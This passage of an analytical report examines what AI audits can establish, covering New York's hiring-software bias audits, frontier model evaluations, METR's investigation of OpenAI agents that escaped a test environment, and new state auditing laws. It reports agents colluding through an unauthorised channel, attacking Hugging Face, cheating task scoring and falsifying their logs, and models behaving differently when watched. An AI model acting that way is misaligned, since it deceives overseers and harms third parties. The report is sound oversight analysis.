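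A low ratio does not prove that software chooses badly. If one group's applicants are better qualified on average, accurate software will select them more often. Federal law lets an employer defend a hiring test with unequal results by showing that the test is job-related. Whether a low ratio amounts to unlawful discrimination therefore often depends on evidence of how well the software works, which the city's audits do not collect.

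Employers that lack enough real data may use "test data" instead, and Gerchick and colleagues found that some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. An audit of such scores will show roughly equal results across groups no matter how the real software behaves. But only 16% of the reports used test data, while 75% used records of real applicants.

Audits based on real hiring records can also mislead. For scoring software, the city's rules compare how often each group scores above the median, but employers choose their own cut-offs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.25. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an audit can contain very little data from the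 employer that posts it. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor may also leave out particular periods if the published summary discloses this.

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected were missing some of this data. Suppose the 200-applicant example included another 50 people who had not given their sex. If all 50 were women whom the software rejected, only 40 of 150 women advanced, and the ratio drops from 0.8 to 0.53. If all 50 were women whom it advanced, the ratio rises to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues assumed this kind of worst case for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% under the more realistic assumption that applicants with missing data resembled the others.

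### Why a missing audit is hard to interpret

In late 2023 Wright and colleagues sent 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each, as a keen job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had posted both.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use such software, may not know about the law, may have decided that the law does not apply to it, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have sent its notices by email, hidden the report in an obscure part of its website, or commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others were required to. Of 26 employers that answered their enquiries,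 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for New York jobs.

There is some evidence that employers hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began searching. A company's lawyers might well advise withholding a bad audit, because the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year, while a published low ratio could help someone win a larger discrimination case.

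Gerchick and colleagues later assembled 116 audits from 44 reports, up to November 2024, and found that 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is a share of audits, so it can't be compared directly with the 2.3% of ratios that were low in the earlier sample. An audit laid out like the city's example contains 23 ratios. If each had a 2.3% chance of being low, about four in ten audits would contain at least one low ratio. The later audits were therefore probably only somewhat less favourable than the earlier ones. Audits were still scarce. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one.

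### The Comptroller's review and the changes of 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency responsible. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

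The agency had checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. These companies were probably among the more conscientious employers, since they had published audits at all.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. This is weak reassurance because applicants seldom know whether software assessed them, so they have little reason to complain. The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints, closer review of audits and demonstrations of the software, but declined to look for violations that nobody had reported or to study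 why it received so few complaints.

The agency has become more active since Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November note to clients, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a focus on algorithmic decisions. It advises companies to list any hiring software they use. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. These changes could increase the number of honest audits, but the audits would still measure only the impact ratio.

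### Whether the software can judge applicants

In 2022 researchers were already warning that hiring software might not measure anything useful. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) describes an audit by Rhea and colleagues of Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial products that predict personality. The predictions changed substantially with irrelevant details such as the file format of the résumé, and a personality score that changes for such reasons cannot be accurate. Also in 2022, Sloane and colleagues warned that auditors would end up "rubber-stamping" flawed systems if they looked only at equal outcomes between groups and ignored the assumptions behind the tool.

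The market has since shifted towards general-purpose language models, and Webster tested eight free chatbots in mid-2025. All could tell a strong résumé from a weak one in broad terms. But several that seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience when résumés did not match the job or contained misleading keywords. Webster uses the term "Illusion of Neutrality" for software that treats groups alike because it barely distinguishes between applicants. These were consumer chatbots, which some managers use informally, so the result does not show how specialised hiring products perform.

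*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on résumé comparisons with known right answers. For each of 186 real job advertisements, a language model wrote a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. The researchers made a weaker version by deleting some of those qualifications and a stronger one by adding some that the employer preferred. The model being tested then had to choose the better-qualified of two versions. Random guessing would be right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, was right 96% of the time, but many models scored below 95%.

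Those pairs were easy because one candidate had everything the other had and more. A model that erred on one pair in 25 could err much more often with real applicants, who usually have different strengths. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models often picked one instead of calling it a tie, and for jobs such as software engineering some favoured Black and female candidates. Larger and newer models generally did better, so today's best would probably score higher. Castleman and colleagues caution that even a high score does not show that a model would work in real hiring.

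Some evidence about specialised products is also encouraging. Webster cites a study of 60 models that one hiring platform built for 26 employers, covering about 400,000 candidates. The impact ratio was 0.93 for Black compared with White candidates and 0.98 for women compared with men. People affiliated with the platform ran the study, so it deserves some caution. Another comparison found a company's own hiring model more accurate and fairer than general-purpose ones. Some hiring software may therefore work well, but the city's audits do not help an employer find out which.

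### How vendors describe their audits

The law makes employers responsible for the audits, but software vendors have reason to publish audits themselves, because one report can reassure many customers. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor that said its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit omitted the number of applicants in each group and whether any had missing data. The vendor may have shown its customers a fuller report, but even excellent ratios would not support the claim, because audits under this law cover race and sex, and almost none of those published examine bias by age or disability.

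In 2024 the auditor Warden AI published a dashboard about software from Beamery, a recruitment technology company. The dashboard graded results green, yellow or red, and every result was green, meaning "clear". Gerchick and colleagues object that the audit relied entirely on test data. Such data can usefully show, before anyone uses the software, how it responds to invented applicants, but readers cannot tell from a green grade that the software was tested only this way. Experiments on traffic-light labels suggest that green considerably raises people's trust in an AI product.

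Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients whose tools failed may not have published their audits.

### The parallel with homeopathy

Of the AI checks considered so far, New York's bias audit most resembles the licensing of homeopathic remedies. European officials do examine how a maker produces and dilutes a remedy, but not whether it relieves any symptoms. Similarly, New York's auditors, when they use real data, do measure how hiring software treats different groups, but not whether it finds good employees, which is why employers buy it. An AI management certificate is a looser match because it certifies the company, as bite-mark certification certified the dentist.

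The homeopathic scheme is stricter than New York's in two respects. A remedy that exceeds the dilution limit cannot use the simplified route, while hiring software with a ratio of 0.33 can stay in use. A remedy's packet must also state that the remedy has no approved therapeutic indications, but New York's rules do not require a statement that the auditor did not test whether the software chooses well.

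The parallel is weaker for the products themselves. There is good reason to think that a 30C pill cannot work, whereas software that reads résumés plausibly can, and the best language models easily do better than chance. Undeserved trust in hiring software will therefore often do less harm. An employer's experience with the software is limited evidence of how well it works, because the employer sees only how the people it hired turned out. If the software wrongly rejects the best applicant, the employer will probably never know.

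People seem to read more into the audits than they contain. The law requires companies to have their software's bias measured, not to get a good result, but soon after it took effect, news reports said that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". Castleman and colleagues write that their method lets auditors measure "validity and fairness", as regulations such as Local Law 144 require, but that law requires nothing on validity. Job seekers are less likely to be misled, since even trained students could rarely find the audits. Employers choosing a product are more likely to see the results, because vendors show them.

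Defenders of the law have a good reply, that it was never meant to test whether the software works. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as an effort to combat discrimination in hiring, and the impact ratio measures one form of that. A restaurant's hygiene grade is not fraudulent just because the inspector did not taste the food. The audits are also more than a formality, since more than half of those published contain a ratio that could embarrass the employer. Even software that chose at random might be an improvement for an applicant whom a prejudiced recruiter would have turned down.

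This reply defends the law better than it defends other uses of the audits. It also assumes that researchers can measure bias consistently, which is less certain than a single ratio suggests. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) describes ten bias tests run on the same ten leading AI models. The tests consistently showed that the models were biased, but the order in which they ranked the models was no more consistent than chance. The direction of the bias also varied. Tests that forced a choice showed models over-correcting in favour of disadvantaged groups, while tests that let models write freely showed ordinary stereotypes. An employer that wanted the least biased model could therefore get a different answer from each test.

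The comparison with homeopathy is therefore mainly a criticism of how vendors and employers use the audits. An employer that posts its ratios and calls them a comparison of selection rates by race and sex is claiming only what the auditor checked. But the same audit can't assure a rejected applicant that the software judged them properly, because software that chose applicants at random could also pass.

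## What outside testing of frontier models can support

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Outside evaluators test them directly for abilities or tendencies that could do harm, such as breaking into computers or deceiving the people in charge, whereas New York's bias auditors calculate one ratio. Evaluators usually report their findings rather than issue a certificate, and the developer may mention the result in the document it publishes with the model.

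Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe what the more thorough of these evaluations involve.

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on terms in a private contract, usually for a few weeks of work.
2. The developer lets the evaluator send questions to several versions of the model, ideally with some safety filters switched off, and shares a few internal documents.
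3. The evaluator runs its own sets of tasks, for example in hacking or biology, and also tries by hand to make the model misbehave.
4. It interviews key staff about who makes safety decisions.
5. It reports what the model did, and what it could not get the model to do.

Most evaluators get much less access than this. They use the model as any customer would, without seeing how the company built it or what its own tests found.

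### What a failed search is worth

If an evaluator gets a model to break into a test network, the model can do it. If the evaluator tries and fails, the result is much harder to interpret. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has this ability, then tests it and never sees it succeed. If the tests had an 80% chance of revealing the ability in a model that has it, the evaluator should now put the chance at about 8%. If they had only a 30% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 23%. In either case the evaluator could truthfully report finding no evidence of the ability, so readers need to know how likely the tests were to reveal it.

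Testing can miss an ability that a model rarely shows. If a model succeeds at an attack once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who tries 50 times has a 95% chance of seeing only failures. A criminal who tries 5,000 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Evaluators can also fail to bring out what a model can do. Its performance depends on the instructions, how long it may reason, and whether it can search the web or run programs. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) calculate in *Frontier Lag* that if a tester gets nine such choices slightly wrong, and each leaves the model with 95% of its ability, the test will show only 63% of that ability, or 39% if each leaves it with 90%. They caution that this treats the choices as independent, while in practice a good choice can make up for a bad one. They also cite work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in which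 better set-ups improved performance on some tasks much more than newer versions of the model did.

A model may also behave differently when it is being watched. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models respond differently to the same task depending on who they think the user is. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, while newer ones do not. The French implant maker PIP could prepare for inspections because its inspectors announced their visits, and evaluators may similarly alert a model to their presence without meaning to.

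Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors should sample how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling ordinary use does not help anticipate new problems. Sampling shows how a model behaves with real customers, which laboratory tests can miss. But a dangerous request may be too rare to appear in a sample, and testers can make such a request on purpose in a laboratory.

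### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much people can rely on an audit's conclusions. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on the company's word.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some documents, a few staff | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
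| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Deeper access to key systems, internal safety files, staff from several departments | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision the auditor asks about | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
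| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor can catch glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. Noticing that the company published only the flattering results takes an AAL-2 auditor, who re-runs some of the company's tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They designed AAL-4 partly for treaties in which the United States and China might each expect the other to cheat.

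The levels could help people tell a strong check from a weak one, which participants in the experiments on AI seals could not do. But an assurance level describes the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company is reckless. A buyer who sees "AAL-3" in an advertisement may well mistake it for a high safety grade.

Brundage and colleagues also concluded that, as of December 2025, AI systems got less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Assessments were one-off, and companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators reassess them. Evaluators examined the models much more than they examined the organisations running them. Evaluators also depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and some companies did not name the evaluators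 they had used.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that audit, certify or insure AI and would gain business if companies took its advice. Its comparison with other industries is still fair and includes their failures. Brundage and colleagues describe how auditors who depended on a few large clients failed at Enron and Wirecard. They also describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud while auditors promise much less. Accountants have had far longer than AI evaluators to correct that belief, so better AI audits alone would probably not stop readers from expecting too much.

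### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking exercise escaped from their test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI published a 37-page account in August. On the same day, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published 91 pages of their own.

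METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms of the investigation. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, what the agents did and why, whether they cooperated, whether they hid their actions, and whether the exercise itself had encouraged them. OpenAI requested the last question.

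The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would be enough. METR also did not check the claims in OpenAI's own account, which it had not seen before publication. A customer deciding whether to trust OpenAI would want to know most of these things. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) points out that OpenAI missed several chances to notice the activity, going back to late May.

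The time on site made a large difference. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and gave the investigators about 285 records of individual agents, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted gaps in its draft reports, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied many more records, bringing the total to about 1,300. This led METR to revise its report significantly. If the investigation had ended on schedule, its findings would have rested on the smaller set of records OpenAI had picked.

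The investigators could not question the main model, a research system that OpenAI had shut down after the incident, so they could only read its records. Many of these ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read a record of two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words. The team therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free credits to use OpenAI's models and estimates that it spent about $400,000 of them.

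According to *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026), the researchers warned that relying on AI in the investigation could weaken their findings. The model that did the reading, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. It also overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and the team did not notice for some time. METR did not catch the model lying but wrote that it could not rule this out.

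METR could spend the credits only on the investigation, so they were not a fee. But because OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied them, it decided how much analysis METR could do and how fast. OpenAI raised the limit tenfold over the three visits, but it could also have refused. At list prices, the credits alone cost about as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. California must certify independent testers by January 2028, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, and those testers may face similar bills.

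METR concluded a good deal within its scope. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had started with tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and looked for ways to cheat the scoring. To check how complete its records were, METR tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that had sent them. It estimated from this that it had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

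METR was more cautious about whether the records were genuine. Some agents had tried to falsify the logs of their own actions, and at least 7% of the records contained faked entries, all of them small and obvious experiments. METR searched for more serious fakery and found none. The search would have missed a perfect forgery, but METR argued that agents moving from crude experiments to perfect forgery would probably have left some intermediate attempts behind, and it found none of those either. This makes a much stronger case than the search alone. METR still said it could not rule out successful tampering, partly because agents gained deeper access to OpenAI's systems after the period it studied.

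OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents affected some judgement calls in drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. Few auditors would disclose this, but the same pressure applies to any evaluator whose next invitation depends on the company it is writing about.

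### Access and independence

Companies have been giving evaluators more access, though unevenly. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a one-month assessment of the risks from AI agents they use internally. But Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's own report to work from for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight".

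Anthropic also had the right to veto that review but did not use it, and METR reports that the company removed nothing and changed no conclusions. This is reassuring about one review, but it is little evidence about reviews in general. If companies vetoed three of every ten reviews, the seven published could still each include a truthful statement that the company had removed nothing.

The terms of outside testing are changing. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it has begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR will publish the results. It also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level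 access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Closer access can make evaluators less independent. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that giving evaluators a desk among the staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo agreed that auditors who drink with the staff on Fridays find it hard to criticise them. But he said that a million documents are useless to an auditor who cannot talk to the people behind them, and METR's experience supports him. Its team spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and relied on them to understand how the company had assembled its data.

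### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Developers and evaluators also rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions used to score models. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. It compared dozens of models' safety scores with their general capability, as measured by ordinary benchmarks, and found that scores on many of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a more capable model and advertise its higher safety score as progress on safety without having done any safety work.

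A safety score that closely tracks general ability can still be meaningful. If the medicines chatbot recommends fewer overdoses because a newer model knows more pharmacology, patients are safer. The correlation matters when a company cites the score as proof of special care, or when readers assume that a high score on one safety test means the model is safe in ways that do not improve with ability. For example, a more capable model could know every correct dose and also be better at deceiving its operators.

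Those models are now more than two years old, and the correlations may have changed. Gringras and Salahshoor have since applied a similar approach to claims about what AI can do. Among 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, they found that the median paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time, and that the gap has been growing. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, and only 18% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the test. They do not know how many of the results would change with a better model. But people can easily take a reassuring result from an old or poorly equipped model as a reason to trust a new one.

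Measuring whether a model would act against its developers is harder still. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for this, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. Cotra was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, though the essay gives a personal view. Cotra also warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature while companies make few claims precise enough to check. Coefficient Giving, which funds such research, likewise calls the science of capability evaluation underdeveloped in *Capability evaluations are not on track*.

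The objection is much stronger for some tests than for others. An evaluator can see whether a model can break into a test network. But nobody yet has an independent way to check an evaluator's judgment about whether the model would try to escape human control if it had the chance, which makes that judgment closer to a bite-mark comparison.

### When safety problems slow development

Cotra writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the recent incidents. Companies would not hold back their own progress for safety work that was only for show.

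The slowdown is some evidence against the view that AI safety work is purely ceremonial in Meyer and Rowan's sense. It would be stronger evidence for testing if an evaluator's verdict had prompted it, rather than a run of incidents.

The companies also reported the slowdown themselves, and outsiders would have trouble checking its size or length. Another incident would have been especially embarrassing at the time, so the decision to slow down may not predict what either company would do in a quieter year or with a competitor close behind. An evaluator with access to the training records could at least confirm that the slowdown happened.

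### How the comparison with homeopathy weakens

Evaluators of frontier models test for the properties people worry about, unlike the officials who register homeopathic remedies. Some of their methods clearly work. If a model writes a program that breaks into a computer, a placebo effect can't explain the result. Gujarat's pollution readings were likewise sound when auditors took them honestly.

A test still covers only part of the risk, for a limited time. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. This can happen even if the company keeps the same model. Suppose an evaluator tests the medicines chatbot in March, when it can only answer questions, and in April the company lets it send repeat orders to a pharmacy. A wrong answer that a patient might have questioned could now lead the pharmacy to deliver the wrong drug.

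Testing the parts of a system separately can also miss what they do together. OpenAI had intended its agents to work alone, and before July 2026 an evaluator might have tested them one at a time and accurately reported what each could do. METR found that once the agents were in contact, they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, and hundreds of them abandoned their tasks to join the attack on Hugging Face.

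## The legal weight of AI audits and registers

When METR published its findings on OpenAI's escaped agents, readers could decide how much to believe. Lawmakers have begun to make some of that decision for them. A statute can require an audit, make it count as evidence in court, or control how a firm advertises it, and each of these can give an AI system legitimacy that its test results do not support. The wording of a law shows what an audit is allowed to prove, but judges, juries and customers may take it to prove more. Most of these laws are too new for courts to have applied them.

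### California's approved auditors

In September 2026 California enacted two connected laws on AI auditing. Under SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate some private AI auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), recognising their "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency will accredit the auditors but will not examine AI systems itself. It has until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria, and developers will not have to hire an IVO even after that.

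Applicants tell the agency which benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants have expert staff and manage conflicts of interest, but the law does not require it to check that the benchmarks measure the risks people care about. Each IVO then files an annual report on its methods and any changes to its governance or funding, but does not have to report which systems it assessed or what it found. Similarly, Britain's Professional Standards Authority at first judged how the Society of Homeopaths ran its register and did not judge the therapy itself. California's agency has somewhat more power because it can suspend an IVO for departing from "appropriate standards", though someone still has to decide which standards are appropriate.

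An early version of SB 813 would have let a developer defend itself against injury claims by showing that an approved body had certified its model. If a certified medicines chatbot had recommended a fatal dose, the certificate could have defeated a claim by the patient's family, even if the judge and jury knew the tests behind it were weak.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a version of the bill without the shield. That version would have created a seven-member commission to publish standards for minimum legal compliance and "advanced" standards for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The signed law includes neither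 the commission nor the two sets of standards.

Under the signed law, when someone claims in a lawsuit that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit "has been performed" under a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This provision may change little, because American courts already treat a firm's compliance with industry practice in much the same way. But it covers only the fact that an audit was performed, not its result. A developer could cite an audit that went badly, although the other side would presumably then ask for the report. It is also unclear which standards will count, because the law mostly directs the agency to set criteria for auditors, not for AI systems.

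Suppose a jury initially thinks a developer is equally likely to have been careful or careless. If 90% of careful developers commission an audit and 60% of careless ones do, learning that this developer commissioned one should raise the jury's estimate that it was careful from 50% to 60%. A jury that mistakenly assumed the audit was strict enough that only 10% of careless developers would pass might arrive at 90%. Treating an audit as relevant but not conclusive does not prevent this mistake, because both juries would be doing so. In American employment cases, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found that judges increasingly deferred to structures such as grievance procedures, which is a reason to expect the same mistake with audits.

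SB 813 also provides that California does not recommend or endorse any AI system, and the agency must say so on its website. A hospital manager reading an IVO's report, or a brochure that quotes it, will probably never visit that website. Makers of American dietary supplements have to print their disclaimer on the packaging, and people mostly ignored it even there. California's statement also addresses a belief that few buyers are likely to hold, that the state itself endorsed a particular chatbot. They may well think that a state-recognised expert endorsed it, and the statement contains no information about how much that expert checked.

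The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, an unregistered firm could still sell a safety certificate for a chatbot, as long as it did not offer to assess those controls.

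California requires registered auditors to show their registration number on all advertising for covered audits. Britain did the opposite for some homeopathic remedies, whose advertisements may not mention the medicines regulator. Customers can use the California number to look up an auditor, and anyone can report misconduct. But the number may also look like a mark of quality, although auditors register by paying a fee and supplying information, and the summary mentions no test of competence.

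The independence rules also became weaker in drafting. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a firm that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit. It adds a general ban on audits by anyone whose relationship with the client could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, which may cover some of the same cases.

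### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut's IVO scheme is a pilot that runs from July 2027 to June 2030. Under section 33 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs to check whether AI models follow best practices for preventing injury, property damage, privacy breaches and other harms. Each applicant proposes which risks it will check, what level of each risk is acceptable and how it will measure them.

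One IVO might propose letting a medicines chatbot recommend an overdose in answer to one of every 1,000 dosing questions, and another might propose one in 50. If the department approved both proposals, either IVO could describe the chatbot as verified, and a developer that expected to fail with the stricter IVO could go to the other. Lerner and Tirole's model of forum shopping predicts this behavior for products that buyers already like. The department can prevent it by rejecting the laxer proposal, and its agreement with each IVO must include minimum standards. But to do either, officials will have to decide for themselves how many overdoses are acceptable.

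The pilot does more than California's law to keep a verification up to date. An IVO must have procedures for reassessing a model, and if necessary suspending its verification, after a material change to its training data, its purpose or the setting in which people use it. The department can withdraw approval from an IVO if its process is "ineffective or misleading", or if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO said it was checking for and that harm exposes a serious weakness in the IVO's methods.

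A verification is admissible in court only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage and the harm falls within the verification's "state-approved scope". A verification covering single doses would therefore not help the chatbot's maker if bad advice about combining two drugs had injured the patient. No other American scheme described here ties the legal effect of a mark so closely to what the certifier checked. In enforcement cases brought by the Attorney General or state agencies, a verification is inadmissible and creates no presumption or defence.

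Private claimants have less protection. The ban on presumptions covers only enforcement cases, and section 33 has no equivalent of California's "not conclusive" wording and no disclaimer of endorsement. A jury may be impressed to hear that the state approved the scope of a verification.

The evidence rule does not apply to a developer that acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make corrections the IVO required. This exception is presumably meant to deny such a developer the benefit of its verification, but it removes the whole rule, including the part that keeps verifications out of enforcement cases. Under a literal reading, a developer that lied to its IVO might be able to show its certificate to a judge in a case brought by the state, when an honest developer could not. Legislators can hardly have intended this, and a court would probably avoid this result.

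### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to be audited. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to add a yearly outside audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that from 2028 the audits will apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that build the most heavily trained models. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, describes any important deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

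Much of the audit checks whether the developer followed its own plan. The Act requires each large developer to write and follow a safety framework, including its own thresholds for catastrophic risks (those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage). If a developer promises to hold back any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks, then releases one that completes 45%, the auditor can truthfully report compliance without asking whether the threshold should have been 20% or whether the tasks resembled real attacks.

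Auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 are in a similar position, since they check a company's management against limits that the company mostly sets itself. Illinois's audits should be more informative than ISO certificates, because the auditor sees unredacted documents and critics will be able to challenge the published report. But a developer may forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, and may require the auditor to read them only on its premises. METR's investigation at OpenAI depended on extensive access to records, so such restrictions could seriously limit what an auditor finds.

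Illinois requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience with experts in the safety of frontier models. The CPA Practice Advisor column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* points out that the state set up no licence, register or disciplinary board for these auditors. California has a register and a way to designate experts but no compulsory audit. Together the two states have most of a system, though neither law requires Illinois's developers to choose an auditor from California's list.

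Only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, $3 million is at most 0.6% of annual revenue. A developer that wants to keep its customers may worry more about what the published report contains.

In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal centre would license IVOs, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year to assess whether their safety framework is adequate as well as whether they follow the law. Adequacy is closer to what the public wants to know, but it is much harder to judge than compliance. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals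 for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are known to be difficult to build, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. An auditor might therefore have to give a professional opinion where no accepted test exists, as bite-mark examiners did.

### The White House accord

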